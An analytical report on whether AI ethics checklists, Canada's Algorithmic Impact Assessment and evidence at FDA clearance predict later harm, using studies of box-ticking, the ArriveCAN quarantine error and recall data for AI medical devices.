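A few interviewees worked at companies with a stronger process, where teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any use that the assessment identified as sensitive. They mostly liked this arrangement. Others had mixed feelings about checklists, but thought a form could at least bring a project to the attention of an expert who would ask harder questions. In both cases, the form is useful because it leads to further review.

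People also leave problems they notice unaddressed for reasons other than commercial pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where most people care strongly about preventing harm. One was developing a tool to estimate the risk of forced labour at sea and believed that responsible development required spending time with the people it affected. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. A software developer said that the ethical questions were for whoever used the technology, not for the person who built it.

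But one team in the same study turned a concern into a design decision. It was building a tool to identify workers who might be victims of exploitation, and considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Front-line staff supported the idea, but the developers decided against it because photographs could put workers in danger. They could do this without persuading another department, which many ethics staff at large companies can't.

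### Forms completed for somebody else

Nahar and colleagues saw box-ticking more directly when, before testing their vivid stories, they spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had produced templates and training and coached data scientists through the process. One data scientist filled in only the part of a design template about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Another team filled them in after doing the work, only to show clients that it had complied.

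A form that the team fills in after making its decisions cannot influence them, and the team has a reason to write whatever will satisfy the client. On file, though, it may look exactly like one filled in carefully at the start. Dates would help tell the two apart, as would a record of which answers changed during the project and what the team did as a result.

One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that the project had none. That might have been true. In the invented organisation from earlier, only 5% of projects cause harm, so a team that writes "no concerns" without thinking will be right 19 times out of 20 and can keep doing it for years without seeing any reason to stop.

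These observations come from one organisation, and the researchers took notes because they could not record the meetings. They may have missed informal conversations about ethics. At least some of the forms were optional, and a compulsory form might get more attention. But when managers asked directly for the work, data scientists still tended to do the minimum. Nahar and colleagues quote a participant in Balayn's research who claimed more broadly that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

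### Symbolic compliance

Whole organisations can behave like the team that filled in its forms for a client. In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts procedures that satisfy a rule on paper without changing its underlying practice. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, described how this happened with US employment law. Deng and colleagues summarise her argument and suggest that something similar may be happening with AI.

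The process starts with a vague law that forbids employers to discriminate but doesn't spell out everything they must do to comply. Employers respond by setting up visible procedures, such as an anti-discrimination policy or a complaints system, and personnel departments hire specialists to run them. Courts then start to treat these procedures as evidence that the employer took proper care, even if its hiring and promotion decisions have not changed. This gives other employers a good reason to copy the procedures, whether or not they reduce discrimination. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy law.

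Checks can turn into box-ticking even when everyone involved is honest. A lawyer may want a record of the company's efforts, and a manager may believe that the specialists are dealing with the problem. The same could happen with AI. If regulators or customers accept a completed impact assessment as proof of care, a company can satisfy them without changing the product.

Ali and colleagues use a related idea from research on organisations, called decoupling, which can happen in two ways. In the first, a company has a policy but employees don't follow it, as with the data scientists who ignored their assessment templates. In the second, employees follow the policy but it has little connection with the outcome. A team might answer every question on a checklist carefully and still cause harm because the list left out an important danger. Training people to take checklists seriously could help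 with the first problem but would do little for the second.

Rules can also lead to real improvements. According to the review, practitioners often use existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for ethics work, and some companies create jobs and internal policies before a law takes effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask organisations to explain their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk, rather than just requiring a completed template. This would make box-ticking harder, although a company could still write a convincing explanation for a bad decision.

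### When software reviews the answers

Some companies are now considering automating the reviewer's job. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. People had carried out nearly all of the company's reviews of whether new features might violate privacy, harm children or spread misinformation, but Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

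According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta's automated system would assess risks using questionnaires filled in by product teams. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process. But Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* reports that the company was also considering AI reviews in sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

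There is a reasonable case for automation, since human reviewers with too many forms to read will probably start ticking boxes themselves. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated work but would need human checks. Another former employee doubted that faster reviews were in Meta's interest, given how closely outsiders examine its new products.

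The main danger is that a questionnaire contains only what the team chose to write. A human reviewer who finds an answer vague can ask to see the product. Software could also ask follow-up questions, but if it relies only on the team's answers, it may pass a project because the team overlooked or downplayed the main risk.

A lot also depends on how the company decides which projects are low-risk. Suppose the invented organisation automates 900 of its 1,000 reviews and leaves 100 to people. If it chooses those 100 at random, people will see only about 5 of the 50 harmful projects. With perfect sorting, they would see all 50, along with 50 harmless ones. To find out where a real system falls between these extremes, a company could have people review a random sample of the projects the software approved.

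### What box-ticking does to a checklist's record

Box-ticking can make a checklist miss more harmful projects without making its flags any less reliable. In the original example, when teams answered carefully, the checklist flagged 30 of the 50 harmful projects and 170 harmless ones. Suppose half of all teams now write "no concerns" without thinking, and that these teams are as likely as the others to have a harmful project. The checklist will then flag only 15 harmful projects and 85 harmless ones. Its sensitivity falls from 60% to 30%, but 15% of flagged projects are still harmful, so a manager who looks only at flagged projects will not notice the change.

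The damage is different if teams answer carefully but nobody has the power to act on their answers. The table compares these cases, where "acted on" means the organisation fixes every real danger the checklist flags.

| | Careful answers, flags acted on | Half of teams tick boxes, flags acted on | Careful answers, flags ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful projects flagged | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Flagged projects that are dangerous before any fixes | 15% | 15% | 15% |
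| Total harms after release | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Relative risk after release | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The organisation that ignores its flags has the most harm, but its checklist also predicts harm best, because nobody acts to prevent the harm it flags. A high relative risk of harm in flagged projects, compared with unflagged ones, can therefore be a sign that the checklist answers are informative but the sign-off isn't working.

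### How common box-ticking is

Box-ticking is very likely a widespread problem. Interviewees in different jobs, companies and years describe the same pressures, and Nahar and colleagues saw some of the resulting behaviour themselves. Employees also have little reason to invent stories that make their own work look bad.

But the interviews don't show what share of checklists people complete without thinking. If 120 of 161 papers mention a lack of support, that doesn't mean the same share of companies fail to provide it, because a paper can count even if only a few people raised the issue. Many studies also recruit volunteers through professional contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories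 may have been unable to talk.

Some of the evidence also comes from people's expectations rather than their experience. The 48 practitioners in the 2020 study were helping to design a fairness checklist, so their worries about superficial answers were partly predictions. In the 2024 study, only four of the 13 participants had used an AI ethics or fairness checklist, and the others had to imagine how they would fit one into their work.

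Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing a random sample of completed forms with project records. They could check whether each team had run the tests it mentioned, when it filled in the form and whether anything changed afterwards. They would need access to confidential files, which may be why so many studies rely on interviews instead.

Measuring the harm that box-ticking causes would be harder still. The harm would be small if teams rush through the form mostly when a project really is harmless, but it could be large if they do so mostly when a deadline is close and the product has serious problems. Interviews can't settle which is true. Researchers would have to follow carefully checked and carelessly checked systems after release and count what goes wrong. They would also have to allow for other differences between the teams, since one that rushes its checklist may also rush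 its testing.

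## Canada's mandatory assessment and the ArriveCAN quarantine error

To compare a form with what happened afterwards, researchers need the answers, the score and the outcome. Few organisations publish all three, but the Canadian government comes closer than most. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software that makes decisions about members of the public or helps officials make them, and they must publish the results. Two official investigations later recorded what went wrong with one of these systems, a border app called ArriveCAN.

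### How answers become duties

The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, lists the maximum points for each part.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
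| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Many of the risk questions concern what is at stake, such as how long the effects of a decision could last, whether anyone can reverse them and whether the system uses personal information (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). A carefully built system for disability benefits could therefore score higher than a carelessly built one for fishing permits. The score reflects how much damage a failure could do more than how likely a failure is, which limits how well it can predict harm.

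The risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

Suppose a department's system has 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points. Those 61 points are 79% of the mitigation points available, so the department gets no deduction and the system is rated Level III. The table shows two small changes that would each move it to Level II.

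| | Risk points | Mitigation points | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
| Six fewer risk points | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II |

The level determines which precautions the department must take. These are some of the duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), the version that applied to ArriveCAN.

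| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one kind, such as a university expert | At least one kind | At least two kinds, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Public notice | None | Notice in plain language | Notice and a description of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Human role | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
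| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties applied at every level, including testing the data for unintended bias before launch and setting up a way to monitor the results. But in the example, with one more mitigation point, a person would no longer have to make the final decision and the head of the department would no longer have to approve the system. Any cut-off creates cases like this, but they are more worrying here because the department scores its own system and knows which answers would bring extra work.

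Formally, the assessment is a recurring review. The department should complete the form when design begins and again before the system goes into use. It must then review its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### When nobody knows the answer

The guide instructs departments to "select the lowest score option" when they cannot answer a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which covers a version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, includes the same instruction, so the instruction has remained through at least one major revision.

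Scoring unknown answers as zero is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it understates the danger. If the department in the example did not know the answers behind six of its 90 risk points, it would record 84 and move from Level III to Level II. It would then have fewer duties because it knew less about the system, even though the system was just as dangerous.

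The problem is probably worst at the design stage, when teams know least about their system. The second assessment, just before launch, should correct some of the early answers. Giving unknown risks the highest score instead would create another problem, because many early projects would land in Level IV and teams might guess rather than admit they didn't know. Publishing the number of unknown answers next to the score would avoid both problems.

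The 2025 wording is slightly better because it lets a department answer "Unsure" when asked whether its data represent the people it serves or contain biases that could lead to discrimination. The department must then explain why. The document does not list the points for that answer, so it is unclear whether choosing "Unsure" raises the score. An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* showed a score of 0 and Level I for a blank form.

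### A border app and its assessment

ArriveCAN started as a way to replace paper forms during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* (2024), the Canada Border Services Agency launched it on 29 April 2020 to collect contact and health information from people entering the country. The Public Health Agency of Canada was in charge of the app at first and set its health requirements. The app was initially voluntary. The government made it compulsory for air travellers about seven months after the launch and for people arriving by land in March 2021.

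The Public Health Agency of Canada published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) in October of that year, about a year and a half after ArriveCAN's launch. The assessment's title on the Open Government Portal refers only to "Proof of Vaccination Recognition". According to its description, the app scanned travellers' vaccination documents and read the text automatically.

The assessment put the system in Level II, partly because a mistake seemed easy to correct. If the app could not recognise a traveller's proof of vaccination, a border officer would look at the document and decide what the traveller had to do. The health agency therefore described the effects of the app's output as reversible and brief.

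Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022) reported an apparent contradiction in the assessment. One part described the app as only assisting human decision-makers, while another stated that decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement". Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that both could not be true. But the directive uses exactly the same words to state what it allows for every Level I and II system, so the second phrase was probably standard wording about the rules rather than a description of the app. Readers could not reasonably be expected to know that, and the form left them unsure who made the decision.

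The health agency had written the assessment, but it handed responsibility for ArriveCAN to the border agency on 1 April 2022, before the serious error happened.

### The release of 28 June 2022

The border agency released version 3.0 of ArriveCAN on 28 June 2022. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) reports that some people using Apple devices selected the travellers for their trip, saved the form and finished it later. For them, the app failed to determine whether they were exempt from quarantine and left the answer at its default, "false".

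When these travellers reached the border, officers looked them up in a different program, which made its own calculation and correctly showed them as vaccinated and exempt. The officers therefore had no reason to change anything, but ArriveCAN updated its result only when an officer made a change. The error remained, and the app later sent the travellers notifications and emails telling them to quarantine or risk a fine of up to $5,000. Health officials could also phone anyone who didn't respond, and the data they received contained the same error.

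About 10,200 people received false quarantine orders. The border agency identified the fault from travellers' complaints on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July. The health agency emailed the travellers on 26 July, four weeks after the release. Some travellers told Global News that they found no way to get the mistake corrected. Nobody knows how many people obeyed the orders, so far fewer than 10,200 could have stayed home needlessly.

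The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The report identifies three failures.

The first was testing. The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and another 2,700 to check that existing features still worked. It argued that nobody can find every error before a release. The Commissioner agreed, but pointed out that the agency had not shown that saving a form on an Apple device and returning to it later was unusual. The agency also knew this type of mistake could happen. Since at least 27 April 2022, its website had offered a contact form for vaccinated travellers who were getting quarantine notices.

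The second failure was in human review, because the officers' decisions did not control the messages. The third was in correction, because the agency took more than two weeks to identify the new fault, even though phone staff had been telling vaccinated callers since May to ignore false notices. The agency did not accept that any of this broke the law. It at first refused to correct the stored records, but had corrected them by 30 May 2023.

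The Auditor General also found that, of 25 major ArriveCAN releases, 12 had no evidence of user testing, 10 had incomplete results, and only three had complete results. This does not necessarily conflict with the thousands of test cases for version 3.0. The agency may have tested other releases without documenting the tests, though undocumented tests are of little use to whoever has to approve a release.

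### Whether the agencies broke the assessment rule

Matt Malone, a law professor, said in parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca that the government should have assessed the app at the outset, but that the only assessment he knew of came a year and a half later. He also said the government had not repeated it for major updates, including the June 2022 release, which added an advance customs declaration to the Apple version.

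The dates support his claim of a delay, but the published assessment was not necessarily late. It covered the recognition of vaccination documents, which the app cannot have included in April 2020 because there were no COVID-19 vaccines yet. The 2021 directive required an assessment before an automated decision system went into use, so whether the health agency met that deadline depends on when the scanning feature went live, not when the app did. The original app may have been closer to a digital form than a decision system, though by 2022 it was clearly deciding who received quarantine orders.

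Malone's argument about updates is stronger. The 2021 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to update the assessment "when system functionality or the scope" of the system changed. Adding a customs declaration to a health app looks like a change in functionality. The border agency could reply that the declaration did not affect how the app read vaccination documents, but that would be a narrow reading of the rule, especially since the release affected who was told to quarantine. The directive did not require reviews on a fixed schedule until 2023.

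Reassessing every release would have been impractical. The Auditor General counted 177 in two and a half years, treating the Apple, Android and web versions separately, while the Canada Border Services Agency (2022) counted more than 70. Reassessing only the 25 major releases would have been more realistic, although still a lot of work during a pandemic.

### Whether a second assessment would have caught the error

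Completing the assessment again would probably not have uncovered the software fault. Even the more detailed 2025 version has questions about matters such as whether a system connects to other IT systems and how serious it would be to wrongly include or overlook someone. A team could answer these accurately without trying to save a half-finished form on an iPhone. Finding the fault required testing that action. After the error, the border agency added 100 test cases for the save feature.

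A careful second assessment had a better chance of finding the weakness in human review. The first assessment had relied on officers to correct the app's mistakes. A reviewer could have followed one traveller's record from the app to the officer's screen to the quarantine message, and seen that an officer's approval did not stop the message. But a busy team could just as easily have copied the answer from the first assessment, since officers were checking travellers at the border.

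The separate programs may also have worked this way since before October 2021. The Privacy Commissioner calls the arrangement a design choice and does not link it to version 3.0. If so, a more thorough first assessment could have found the arrangement, and the main problem was that nobody checked the answer on the form against the system, rather than that nobody repeated the form.

The scoring rules made this worse. The health agency believed that officers would catch mistakes, and this belief helped keep the app in Level II. The directive required a person to make the final decision in Level III but not in Level II. Even in Level III, the agencies might have declared that they already met this requirement, because they thought they did.

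ArriveCAN lacked testing and effective human review. The Privacy Commissioner recommends that software not be able to act against someone by default, and that an officer have to take a recorded step before any such decision takes effect. If ArriveCAN had followed that rule, the fault would still have produced the wrong answer, but a vaccinated traveller would have received a quarantine order only if an officer had also made a mistake. A second assessment would have helped only if it had led someone to build that safeguard or run the missing test.

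### From one case to a rate

It is unclear how a study of whether assessments predict harm should count ArriveCAN, which was rated Level II. If only Levels III and IV count as warnings, the rating was a missed warning, since the system later caused harm. If Level II also counts, the rating was a correct warning. The study could also exclude the case, because the assessment covered document scanning and the fault arose when people saved a form.

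The case shows that a department can complete, score and publish an assessment that relies on a safeguard with a serious gap, even if nobody lies. One case cannot show how often this happens or how many errors the assessments have prevented. ArriveCAN attracted two investigations because it was a large, controversial programme that went wrong, and a similar system with a similar assessment may have run for years without trouble.

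There are too few other government assessments to estimate sensitivity. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. If 5% of systems cause harm, as in the invented organisation from earlier, about one of the 22 would be harmful.

The quality of the assessments also varies. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible for the tool, told Kaye that IT departments had often completed the early ones, and that technical staff may lack the background to judge legal and social effects. He thought quality had improved over five years, especially when departments sought optional help from his team. His role makes him well informed, but he is not an independent source. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, still relies on the assessments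 as the main public source about software that affects his clients, so they can be useful to outsiders even if they do not predict harm.

The newer federal AI register, first published in November 2025, covers many more systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, 44% are still in development and 39% are in use.

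Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the entries. They also cite a separate register in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. They are probably right that there is a gap between the rules and what departments do, but these figures do not measure how many departments broke the rules, because the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients and does not require a final assessment until shortly before use. An internal translation tool would not need an assessment, but a tool that employees use to sort visa applications might, so a tool "for employees" can still affect the public.

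Many of the register's entries describe the expected gains in speed but not how the system could fail or how staff should check its output. The register does not list Chinook, software that the immigration department has used in processing visa applications, under that name. The information that Das and colleagues list for each entry includes the developer, the data sources and the intended results, but not an impact level or a record of complaints or errors.

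The published assessments already provide some of the data researchers need. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that sorts employment insurance cases lists the points next to the answers, so a study could test individual questions as well as the total score. Researchers still lack a record of what went wrong after launch, collected in the same way for systems at every impact level.

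## Whether evidence at clearance predicts recalls of AI medical devices

The Canadian records include answers but few outcomes. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence for most of them, and a database of recalls. The list includes devices that were never recalled, so researchers can calculate recall rates.

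Two teams have used these records to test whether the evidence available at clearance, the FDA's usual permission to sell a device, is linked to later recalls. Both looked at whether makers had reported clinical evidence, a narrower question than most items on a launch checklist and easier to verify. Neither team studied ethics questionnaires, and recalls are an imperfect record of harm.

### What a recall records

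The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recall can mean removing a product from use, repairing it, changing its settings or relabeling it. The FDA's three recall classes range from Class I, where there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death, to Class III, where it is unlikely to cause any health problem, so a recall can follow a fault that hurt nobody.

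Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, so a careful company may recall a device that another would quietly fix. Some harm may also never lead to a recall. For example, doctors may not notice that a program misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause. Software design accounted for 42%, and companies were still investigating another 23%. The FDA's records have 42 categories of cause, but none for unfairness or privacy. Researchers can learn something about faulty products from recalls, but very little about whether a checklist's fairness questions work.

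### Early recalls and who made the device

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, and 79 of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. The share of devices recalled that early is much smaller. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of all devices had a recall within one year of clearance and 8.2% within five.

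Nearly all these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to test the device on new patients. Lee and colleagues read the FDA's summaries to see whether each maker had reported a test on new patients, a test on existing data, or no clinical validation.

They found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. When recalls are rare, an odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

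The link with ownership was stronger. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (interval 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too quickly. But large companies may also sell more units, so more people can discover a fault, and have more staff to handle recalls.

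A form designed only to predict recalls should therefore include a question about who owns the company, even though taking a company private would probably not make its scanners safer.

### Treating a missing study as a warning

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. It uses data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which recorded whether each device's public summary reported a clinical performance study. The summaries for 218 devices stated that there had been no such study, and those for another 180 did not specify.

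| Clinical study | Recalled | Not recalled | Total | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 | 492 | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 17 | 201 | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 13 | 167 | 180 | 7.2% |
| All devices | 43 | 860 | 903 | 4.8% |

A reviewer who flagged every device with no study or with missing information would have flagged 398 devices, including 30 of the 43 that makers later recalled, a sensitivity of 70%. Of the 860 devices without a recall, 492 would have passed, a specificity of 57%. Makers recalled 7.5% of the devices that would have been flagged (the positive predictive value) and 2.6% of those that would have passed, a relative risk of about 2.9.

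This flag is better than chance, since a reviewer who picked 398 devices at random would have caught about 19 of the 43 recalled ones. But it still produces about 12 false alarms for each correct warning, so a regulator could not reasonably reject every flagged device on the flag alone. The regulator could instead ask the makers of those devices for more evidence, which would be a much smaller burden than a rejection.

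A question about product type would have predicted recalls better. Makers recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12%), compared with 14 of the 664 that were only software (2%).

| | No study reported | Includes hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Devices flagged | 398 | 239 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 67% |
| Specificity | 57% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 12.1% |
| Relative risk | 2.9 | 5.8 |

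Hardware can break in ways that software can't. Software companies may also fix more faults through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues did not count unless the company labelled them as recalls. Whatever the reason, whether a product was hardware or software predicted recalls better than the evidence did. A launch checklist should have to predict harm better than simple facts like this before anyone credits its more searching questions.

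The two recall studies do not confirm each other independently, because both teams started from the FDA's list, about three months apart, and most of the devices must be the same. Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices, while Ren and colleagues counted 43. Lee and colleagues' sample had 47 more devices, but these are unlikely to explain 17 more recalled ones, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

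### What remains after adjustment

Devices without a study may differ from the others in ways that also affect recalls. If more of them include hardware, for example, the hardware could explain part of the difference in recalls. Ren and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for more than 30 characteristics and how long each device had been on the market.

The results are hazard ratios, which here compare two groups of devices by the rate at which makers recall devices that they have not recalled before. The hazard ratio for devices with missing information was 1.39 compared with devices that had a reported study, meaning that their rate of first recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high.

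The 95% credible interval around that figure was 0.84 to 3.52, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in this range, given the model and its starting assumptions. The data are consistent with a slightly lower recall rate as well as one more than three times as high.

Ren and colleagues overstate their finding when they call missing information one of the most significant factors in their model. They counted a characteristic as increasing risk if there was at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio was above 1, so a characteristic could meet that standard with a one-in-five chance that it did not increase risk.

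They also estimated the chance of a recall within a year for a typical device, in this case a radiology product from North America that combined software with hardware and had no reported problems.

| Clinical study | Estimated recall risk within a year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 3.7% | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| None | 4.9% | 1.6% to 16.8% |
| Information missing | 5.4% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

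In the raw figures, the recall rate was about three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one. In the model, the risk was about a third higher, or one extra recall a year for roughly every 80 devices, and the intervals overlapped almost completely.

Clinical evidence may matter more than this result suggests. Only 43 devices were recalled, which left little data for estimating the association with each characteristic, and Ren and colleagues chose a method that pulls weak associations towards zero. They also adjusted for problems reported after launch. Poor testing can lead to faults that people report before the maker recalls the device, so adjusting for those reports can remove part of the effect of poor testing.

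A reviewer at launch has no such reports to adjust for. If the reviewer can ask only this one question, the raw relative risk of 2.9 is a better measure of what the answer predicts. The adjusted figures suggest that the answer adds much less once the reviewer also knows the type of product and how it has performed.

### Riskier devices get more testing

Comparisons of tested and untested devices can also mislead in the other direction, because regulators demand the most evidence for the most dangerous products. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 510(k) devices with devices that went through premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical trials. Among 28,556 devices of all kinds, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The FDA sending risky devices down this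 route is a much more likely explanation than trials making devices dangerous. The same confounding by indication made good preventive care look useless in the Rotterdam stroke study.

In the data from Windecker and colleagues, makers recalled 4 of the 53 AI devices with a prospective or randomised study, but only 1 of the 193 with a study of existing data. This may be because makers run more demanding studies for riskier products, though four recalls are too few to be sure.

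Comparing high-risk devices only with each other is one way to reduce this problem. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, compared 193 devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 68 of them, or 35%, had a serious recall by July 2025. Most characteristics of the devices, their studies and their approval process had no significant link with serious recalls.

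Two exceptions are relevant to checklists. Class I recalls were more common when the main study had no comparison group (33%) than when it compared several groups at the same time (6%), so the quality of the evidence may matter more than whether a study exists. Serious recalls also affected 40% of devices for which the FDA had required a further study after approval, compared with 23% of the others. The FDA's reviewers may have correctly identified uncertain products, but the extra studies may also have uncovered faults that nobody would otherwise have found.

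Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, studied problem reports instead of recalls. They used a language model to read the summaries of more than 1,200 AI devices. Devices with clinical testing had 0.43 times the hazard of a first problem report compared with devices without it (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.75). This fits the raw recall figures. However, the model's classifications of clinical testing matched those of human readers only 81% of the time, and Li and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

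The study found a much stronger link with recalls of a device's predecessor, the earlier product its maker had used to show equivalence. If the predecessor had a recall, the hazard of a first report about the new device was 6.5 times as high. The new device may have inherited a flaw, or the same company may report problems more diligently. A launch checklist could easily include a question about past failures of the product a new system is based on, and an outsider could verify the answer.

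### Problem reports that may have followed the recall

Ren and colleagues also checked each device against two collections of post-launch safety information. MAUDE is the FDA's database of problems reported by manufacturers, health workers and others. CORE-DB gathers safety notices from the websites of regulators in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
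|---|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| CORE-DB only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Some of the reports behind the gap between 50% and 2.7% may have been consequences of a recall rather than warnings of one. Ren and colleagues included reports up to the end of August 2024 and do not describe excluding those that came after a device's recall.

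A large recall of Philips breathing machines, which were not AI devices, shows how big this effect can be. According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), Philips submitted 30 reports of crumbling foam between 2011 and April 2021, when it told the agency it planned to act. From then until the end of September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports. Philips (2022) says complaints rose steeply after it made the issue public, and it classed 93% of roughly the first 90,000 reports as alleged malfunctions without serious injury. An analyst who ignored the dates could wrongly conclude that a large number of complaints had predicted the recall.

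Another problem is that a European notice may announce the same corrective action that the FDA records as a recall, which would make the notice a second record of the recall rather than a forecast of it. MHRA's *What are FSNs and FSCAs?* (2025), a leaflet from the UK medical devices regulator, explains that manufacturers use these notices to tell customers what to do about a risk.

Some reports come before a recall. Healio (2024) describes a study of heart devices in which between 6 and 54 complaints were made before the most serious recalls began. To find out how often this happens with AI devices, researchers would need to compare the dates of reports and recalls and count only the reports that came before a recall.

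Even then, the databases would miss many failures, since 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The model's forecasts for flagged devices are also very uncertain. For a typical device with no clinical study and a usage problem in the European notices, Ren and colleagues estimate a 49% chance of recall within a year, with a credible interval from 10% to 98%. A genuine warning of this kind also arrives only after people have started using the device, which is too late for the original sign-off.

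### Ethics forms and recorded AI incidents

No published study appears to follow AI systems from their answers on an ethics form or impact assessment to recorded incidents and compare them with systems that had none. Two studies come close, but neither can show whether the answers predict harm.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The study ran automated searches of the incident reports for signs of safeguards described in European law and US guidance. Only 0.4% of the incidents showed evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

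The incidents don't establish that skipping the assessment leads to problems, because news stories about a faulty algorithm rarely discuss its paperwork and the EU law applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues also warn that evidence of an assessment may be missing because of poor reporting rather than because no assessment was done.

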